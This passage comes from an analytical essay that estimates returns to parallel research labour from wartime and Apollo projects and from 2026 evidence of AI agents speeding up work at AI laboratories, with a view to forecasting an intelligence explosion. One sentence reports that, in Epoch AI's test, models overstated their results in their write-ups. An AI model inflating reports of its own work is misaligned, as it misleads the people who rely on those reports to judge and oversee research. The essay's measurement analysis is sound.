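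If each route had only a 10% chance of working, trying five at once would cut the average time from 30 years to about seven, and λ would be nearly 0.9. Trying routes in parallel therefore helps most when researchers are very unsure which one will work and have many to try.

Parallel approaches can also hinder each other. During the war, some researchers worked on growing penicillin from mould while others tried to make it chemically. Gross and Sampat cite a claim that drug companies hesitated to build factories for the mould method because the chemical method might succeed and make those factories worthless.

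Some steps in the Manhattan Project had to wait for others. Researchers in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, but their experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The army had to build much larger reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Scientists did not learn until 1944, when reactors began to supply plutonium, that it would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned, which fires one piece of material into another. The laboratory at Los Alamos had to turn to implosion, a harder design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives. It had already begun work on implosion, which saved time, but extra designers could not have tested reactor plutonium before it existed.

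Apollo saved time by cutting the number of steps. NASA used "all-up testing" for the Saturn V rocket, flying all three stages on the first launch, in November 1967, instead of taking the more cautious route of flying the first stage alone and then adding a working second and third stage one at a time. The third launch, 13 months later, carried people around the Moon. All-up testing risked losing a whole rocket to a fault in one stage, but it reduced the number of launches needed in sequence, which more staff alone would not have done.

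### An estimate of λ, and why it moves so much

Jones's equation gives a way to estimate λ from a project with a fixed goal. If research input is roughly constant in each case, then:

time at the old effort / time at the new effort = (new effort / old effort)^λ

The difficulty exponent, β, cancels out because researchers must overcome the same difficulties whether they work quickly or slowly. The estimate then requires only the rise in effort and the resulting speed-up, both of which are uncertain for the Manhattan Project.

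How much effort rose depends first on the baseline. One choice is early fission research, at perhaps $300,000 a year. Another is all fission work under the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that ran it until the army took over in May 1943. Gross and Sampat put those contracts at $19 million, or about $7 million a year.

The size of the surge also depends on which spending counts as research. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945. About 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium, 4% to Los Alamos, and another 4% to a separate category for research and development. The last two total $144 million, or about $48 million a year over three years.

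The speed-up is a guess. If the bomb would have taken 26 years at the old level of effort, the surge made it ten times faster. The table shows the λ that follows from different choices:

| New effort compared with old | Rise | λ if 3 times faster | λ if 10 times faster | λ if 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spending in the peak year, against early research | 3,000-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
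| Research only, against early research | 160-fold | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| All spending in the peak year, against OSRD contracts | 130-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Research only, against OSRD contracts | 7-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.75 |

The estimates range from 0.14 to 1.75. A thousandfold rise in research input would speed up progress less than threefold at the lowest estimate and about 180,000-fold at the highest. Davidson and Houlden's 0.6 is well within this range, but so is almost every other proposed value.

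Research could be defined more narrowly by excluding spending on plant. Wellerstein also reproduces a division of costs into "plant" and "operations", in which plant accounts for 73% of all spending, including half of the Los Alamos money and 91% of the research and development money. Counting only operations in those two categories would reduce research spending to about $14 million a year, only twice the OSRD figure. But this surely understates the research, because it leaves out the people running the uranium plants, who were also learning how to make them work.

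Construction also makes it hard to infer returns to research from the Manhattan Project, because it can respond to money in a way that research doesn't. Between the Chicago reactor and the first test, the time needed to make a bomb's worth of plutonium fell from 70,000 years to less than three. Treating that as the speed-up from a 3,000-fold rise in spending gives a λ of about 1.3, but the speed-up came from paying for much bigger reactors, not from physicists becoming more productive as their numbers grew.

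J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". That matters for AI forecasts because the Manhattan Project expanded both research labour and hardware, whereas a software intelligence explosion involves a huge rise in research labour with no new hardware.

### Governments fund surges when success looks likely

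The bomb project received its enormous budget only after the science looked promising. The predecessor of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was divided over whether fission had any military use, and asked a committee of outside physicists whether to continue. The committee recommended much more research but expected it to take years. Large-scale construction began after further progress in Britain and the United States, and OSRD handed over its work only once researchers understood the basic physics.

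This makes λ look higher than it would in an average field. If a government triples the budget just as a problem becomes solvable, some of the progress that follows would have happened anyway. James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, and most of the agency's projects applied existing science.

The two wartime penicillin programmes show how much the results of research effort depend on the problem. Companies growing penicillin made enough to treat about 40 patients a month in 1942 and enough for about 650,000 by June 1945. The programme to make it chemically involved nine companies, two universities and a government department, and had scientists who promised results within months, but it did not produce a usable method during the war. Both programmes had the same urgency and the support of the same agency, but the first mainly had to scale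 up a process that worked, while the second had to find out how to make a complicated molecule. What the chemical programme learned did help chemists develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government raised its spending on new energy technology to an average of $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, in 2008 dollars. This matched Apollo's yearly average and was nearly twice the Manhattan Project's, yet people have generally judged the results less successful. Stine points out that the energy programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheaper fuel, more varied supplies and less pollution, and that its products had to sell. Falling oil prices also removed much of the demand for them. Still, anyone who estimated the returns to a surge from Apollo alone would have been much too optimistic about the energy programme.

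AI research has some of the features that helped the successful projects. Developers can divide much of it into separate experiments, and they can often measure whether a change works. But making AI better at research in general is a less specific goal than landing on the Moon, and no one can predict when researchers will run out of feasible steps.

### Doubling the budget for medical research

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. This surge was smaller than those of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but closer to ordinary research. The money went to thousands of laboratories with different aims, and little of it paid for anything like the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

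*Be Careful What You Wish For*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, concludes that the doubling did not appear to produce a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research. This is weak evidence for a low λ. Doubling research input raises the pace by 52% if λ is 0.6 and by 23% if λ is 0.3, and judgements of research quality are hardly precise enough to tell the two apart. Medical discoveries can also take a decade or more to prove their worth.

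The problems of adjusting to the change in funding are clearer. Medical schools expanded and hired many young researchers whose salaries depended on winning grants. Agencies with yearly budgets were under pressure to spend the money quickly. After the budget stopped growing in 2003, more scientists were competing for it and a smaller share of applications succeeded, which hurt younger researchers most.

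Higher pay and prices can also absorb part of a surge in spending, because scientists take years to train. If a budget doubles while the cost of employing and equipping each researcher rises by 20%, the money buys only 67% more research effort. With a true λ of 0.6, progress would then speed up by 36% instead of 52%, and someone who measured effort in dollars would estimate a λ of 0.44. The same error affects the Manhattan Project figures, though wartime wage controls probably made it smaller.

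Some of these problems arise only with human researchers. An AI company can start more copies of a trained model without training each one for years, and it can stop them without laying anyone off. It may still have to pay more for chips if its rivals expand at the same time.

### How fast a research workforce can grow

OSRD's records best show how quickly research itself, as distinct from construction, can expand. Its budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43, a 23-fold increase in two years. At their recent hiring rate, the leading AI laboratories would take nearly four years to grow that much.

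The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began with about 20 scientists in November 1940 and grew to nearly 4,000 people. It was testing equipment on the university's roof within two months and eventually supported work on more than 100 different radar systems. Groups worked on separate systems rather than all on one device, and staff spent time with manufacturers and at military bases to find out what needed fixing.

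This 200-fold rise is probably the closest historical match for a surge in AI labour, although it took years rather than days. It shows that a field can find useful work for many more people if one advance opens up many applications, as the cavity magnetron, a British device that generated powerful short radio waves, did for radar. But we can't infer λ from the record, because nobody knows what the original 20 scientists would have achieved by 1945. The larger laboratory would have worked 24 times as fast as the original group if λ were 0.6, and about five times as fast if λ were 0.3. Either speed seems compatible with what the laboratory achieved.

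OSRD as a whole spent over $536 million and produced almost 8,000 inventions and 2,500 scientific articles. Yearly totals would be more useful because they would let us compare output before and after each jump in spending. Even then, it would be hard to measure a radar set and a scientific article on the same scale.

The agency also nearly ran out of people to recruit. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, its research already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Later growth had to rely more on students, recent graduates and engineers, and much of it drew people away from other research. The surge in research on radar and fission was therefore much larger than any rise in American research as a whole.

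The Manhattan Project had to keep replacing workers as well. About 500,000 people worked on it at some point, nearly four times its peak staff. Secrecy limited what OSRD's divisions could tell one another, and they sometimes fought over projects and scarce staff.

AI copies could avoid many of these difficulties, for the reasons Trammell gives, so a large AI workforce might have a higher λ than wartime researchers did. But wartime laboratories could recruit people from many fields, and copies of one model might not match that variety.

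Limits inherent in the work, such as having to run some experiments in sequence, would remain. With hardware fixed, an AI laboratory would also be unable to do what most sped up the bomb, which was to spend money on large facilities such as Hanford. Extra physicists could have designed a better reactor than the one in Chicago, but they could not have built it without that money.

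## What AI labour inside laboratories shows so far, and the experiments that could settle more

Since 2025, AI agents have done a growing share of the research at leading AI laboratories. Their work provides the first evidence about research labour added without hiring people. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But AI labour has grown by far less than a thousandfold, and nobody has measured how much research input it adds, so we can infer little about λ from this evidence.

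### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

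METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

It is also unclear whether progress has settled at a faster rate or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. Including the company's unreleased models makes a single jump much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

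*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt:

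pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% puts AI's share at 44%, and Tadepalli also puts it below half. With a 44% share, AI labour alone would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. This lower figure is the better guide to a feedback loop on fixed hardware, because laboratories could not then add computing power to match their extra labour.

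METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

One year is also too short to show whether returns are falling. Software efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year, so an extra year's worth of progress would leave software three times as efficient as on the old trend. If β is 0.5, that would slow a research workforce of constant size by about 42%. But AI labour was growing during the same months, which could have hidden a slowdown of that size.

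Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration": progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment. She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

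METR's estimate can't show whether the speed-up will compound. Adding a large amount of labour once would double the pace even if r were well below 1, but progress would then slow again. The size of the speed-up is still informative because it exceeded some expert forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year.

### Why tokens, code and task success are not research input

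Laboratories mostly publish figures that are easier to collect than research input, such as spending on agents, lines of code and the share of tasks that agents complete.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). These figures measure how much computation researchers used, but not whether the agents did useful work or repeated each other's. Comparing heavy and light users wouldn't reveal the returns either, because the best researchers may choose to use more AI.

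Converting spending into working time doesn't solve the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September. Research labour would have risen about fourfold if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but by only 31% if it were worth a tenth as much.

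For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also vary widely by type of work.

The time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes one hour, and the person has to redo any failed task from scratch. At a 23% success rate, using the agent adds about 20 minutes per task on average. At 46%, it saves about 20 minutes, or 13% of the original time. The success rate can also fall as agents improve, because researchers may start giving them harder tasks.

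The amount of code produced is also a weak measure of research productivity. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) suggests that some of the extra code may add no research value, for example because researchers enjoy producing it with AI. METR guesses that research and development as a whole would double in speed if researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power.

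In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposes a definition much closer to R, called "serial labor acceleration". AI provides a fourfold acceleration if a company would be equally happy to give it up and instead have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

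The choice of how to measure the rise in labour greatly affects extrapolation. Suppose that AI raised Anthropic's pace 1.7-fold, as METR's guess implies, and that pace is proportional to labour^p. The table shows the implied p for different measures. It is only illustrative, partly because the survey covered technical workers at other organisations.

| Measure of the rise in research labour | Rise | Implied p | Speed-up from a thousandfold rise |
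|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8-fold | 0.26 | 6-fold |
| Productivity reported by Anthropic's engineers | 4-fold | 0.38 | 14-fold |
| Value of work in METR's survey, upper figure | 2-fold | 0.77 | About 200-fold |
| Value of work in METR's survey, lower figure | 1.4-fold | 1.58 | About 54,000-fold |

Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3, near the bottom of this range. The last row is implausible because it would mean that doubling labour on fixed hardware triples the pace. It may result from people underestimating how much AI helped them, or from METR attributing too much of the acceleration to AI. Respondents to the same survey, which METR (2026) published in May, also reported working three times as fast. METR expects this figure to overstate the gain in value.

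Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Everyone worked on the same task, so the difference doesn't come from giving the better model easier work. But the pilot only compares two AI models, and comparing work with and without AI has become hard. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to join its experiments because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low.

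### Inventing a method instead of improving a script

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested a harder part of research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

The same model, Fable 5, did well in METR's pilot, where people worked alongside it on a well-defined task. The contrast suggests that AI can greatly speed up engineering while adding little to the search for new methods. If the two kinds of work are complements, the scarcity of good new methods will limit the gain from more engineering labour. But one invention is a small sample, and a model that achieves 2% of a gain on one attempt might do much better with many attempts or a human's suggestion.

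The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a laboratory that counted the improvements its agents reported would overestimate research input. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, which makes their results weaker evidence of an ability to invent. Each fair repeat of the test requires a new method that is not in any model's training data.

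### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known research effort by agents was in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth external force.

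The agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. This is good evidence that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem without coordination failures ruining the project, but it doesn't show how many of the agents were useful. If a single agent could have found the same proof by working long enough, it would have needed 100 years if λ is 1, two and a half years if λ is 0.6, and two months if λ is 0.3. Distinguishing between these cases would require runs with smaller groups.

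The agents may also have had a good idea of which method to try. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents did start from a promising method, their task was closer to scaling up a known process than to searching among many unknown ones.

Mathematics may also suit large groups of agents better than AI research does. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of finding the key step in a proof. One agent would need 114 years on average, while 10,000 agents would need 100 hours, so λ would be 1. A computer can quickly confirm a correct proof, and other agents can build on it without repeating the work. In AI research, a promising change may need a long training run to test, the result may be partly due to luck, and a gain in a small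 model may disappear in a large one.

Proofs also need little computing power beyond what the agents use, whereas 10,000 agents doing AI research would compete for chips to run experiments. The Navier–Stokes result therefore weakens the case for a low parallelization limit in easily checked work, but provides little evidence on whether fixed computing power would make gains in AI research fade early.

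### Adding agents to the same training problem

Trammell suggests using NanoGPT training to test larger and larger groups of agents over a fixed period. The experiment has to separate the limits of parallel work (λ) from the rising difficulty of further improvements (β). A larger group gets further in the same time and so meets harder problems, which means its final result reflects both.

One solution is to record when each group first reaches the same level of efficiency. β then cancels out, as it does in the Manhattan Project calculation. The table shows the hours needed if ten agents take 100 hours and every group has enough computing power.

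| Agents | Constant λ of 0.6 | Constant λ of 0.3 | λ of 0.6 with a limit at 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 13 | 25 |

A test with only 10 and 1,000 agents couldn't distinguish a low λ from a parallelization limit, because both predict 25 hours. Steady gains up to 10,000 agents would favour the view that past returns will hold, at least for λ. Gains that stopped at some number of agents would favour Trammell's view. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would then show how fast the limit can rise, which determines whether it delays an explosion or prevents one.

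Letting one group work for longer would test the view that returns fall as software nears its limits. With a constant β of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency should take about 1.4 times as long as the last. A steady ratio would favour constant returns. If the ratio kept rising, β would be increasing and r falling, though NanoGPT could reach its own limit long before AI software in general does.

Agents may also remember improvements from the public NanoGPT contest. Researchers could reduce this problem by starting from an unfamiliar model design.

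### Could people have made past discoveries at the same time?

A test based on past improvements would take fewer resources. Researchers could list the changes that made a system more efficient and work out which ones depended on earlier changes. The longest chain of dependent changes limits how much a larger workforce could have sped up the work.

For example, suppose people found 100 improvements one at a time, each taking a week. If the longest chain has five improvements, a large enough workforce could in principle have found them all in five weeks, 20 times as fast. If the longest chain has 50, that workforce would still have needed at least 50 weeks, so it could have been at most twice as fast. Short chains would favour the view that research can absorb a sudden surge, and long ones would favour Trammell's view.

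To find the chains, researchers could add each later improvement to the earliest version of the system and see whether it still helps. They would also need to test combinations, because improvements affect one another. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, for example, the changes together achieved much less than their separate gains implied.

Hindsight makes this test too favourable to large workforces. An improvement may work on an old system even though nobody would have thought of it without seeing an earlier result. A stricter version would give agents only the original system and what people knew at the time, then count how many of the later improvements they find in a single round. That requires agents whose training data stop before the discoveries, and such agents may be too weak for the task.

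### Changing labour and computing power separately

Randomly assigning computing budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would test whether a shortage of computing power limits progress. Varying group size as well would help to distinguish that shortage from a parallelization limit. In the simplest design, some groups get 100 times as many agents, some get 100 times as much computing power for experiments, and some get both. The table shows the expected pace of progress relative to a group that gets neither, assuming λ is 1 and the starting weights are equal.

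| Form of the equation | 100 times the agents | 100 times the computing power | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution of 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.83 | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Parallelization limit already reached | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If extra agents achieve little without more computing power but a great deal with it, that would favour the view that gains fade early on fixed hardware. If they achieve little even with more computing power, the parallelization limit is the better explanation. Large gains without more computing power would favour a software-driven explosion, provided β is low enough.

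Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in larger ones. If they usually do, laboratories could replace many large experiments with small ones, and fixed computing power would be less of an obstacle. If the benefits often disappear in larger runs, early fading becomes more likely. They also suggest measuring how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they say they might consider an explosion less likely.

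Most of these experiments could start with small models, but small models can't show whether the answers hold for the largest ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing a method at the scale of a leading model requires enough computing power to train one, which few organisations have.
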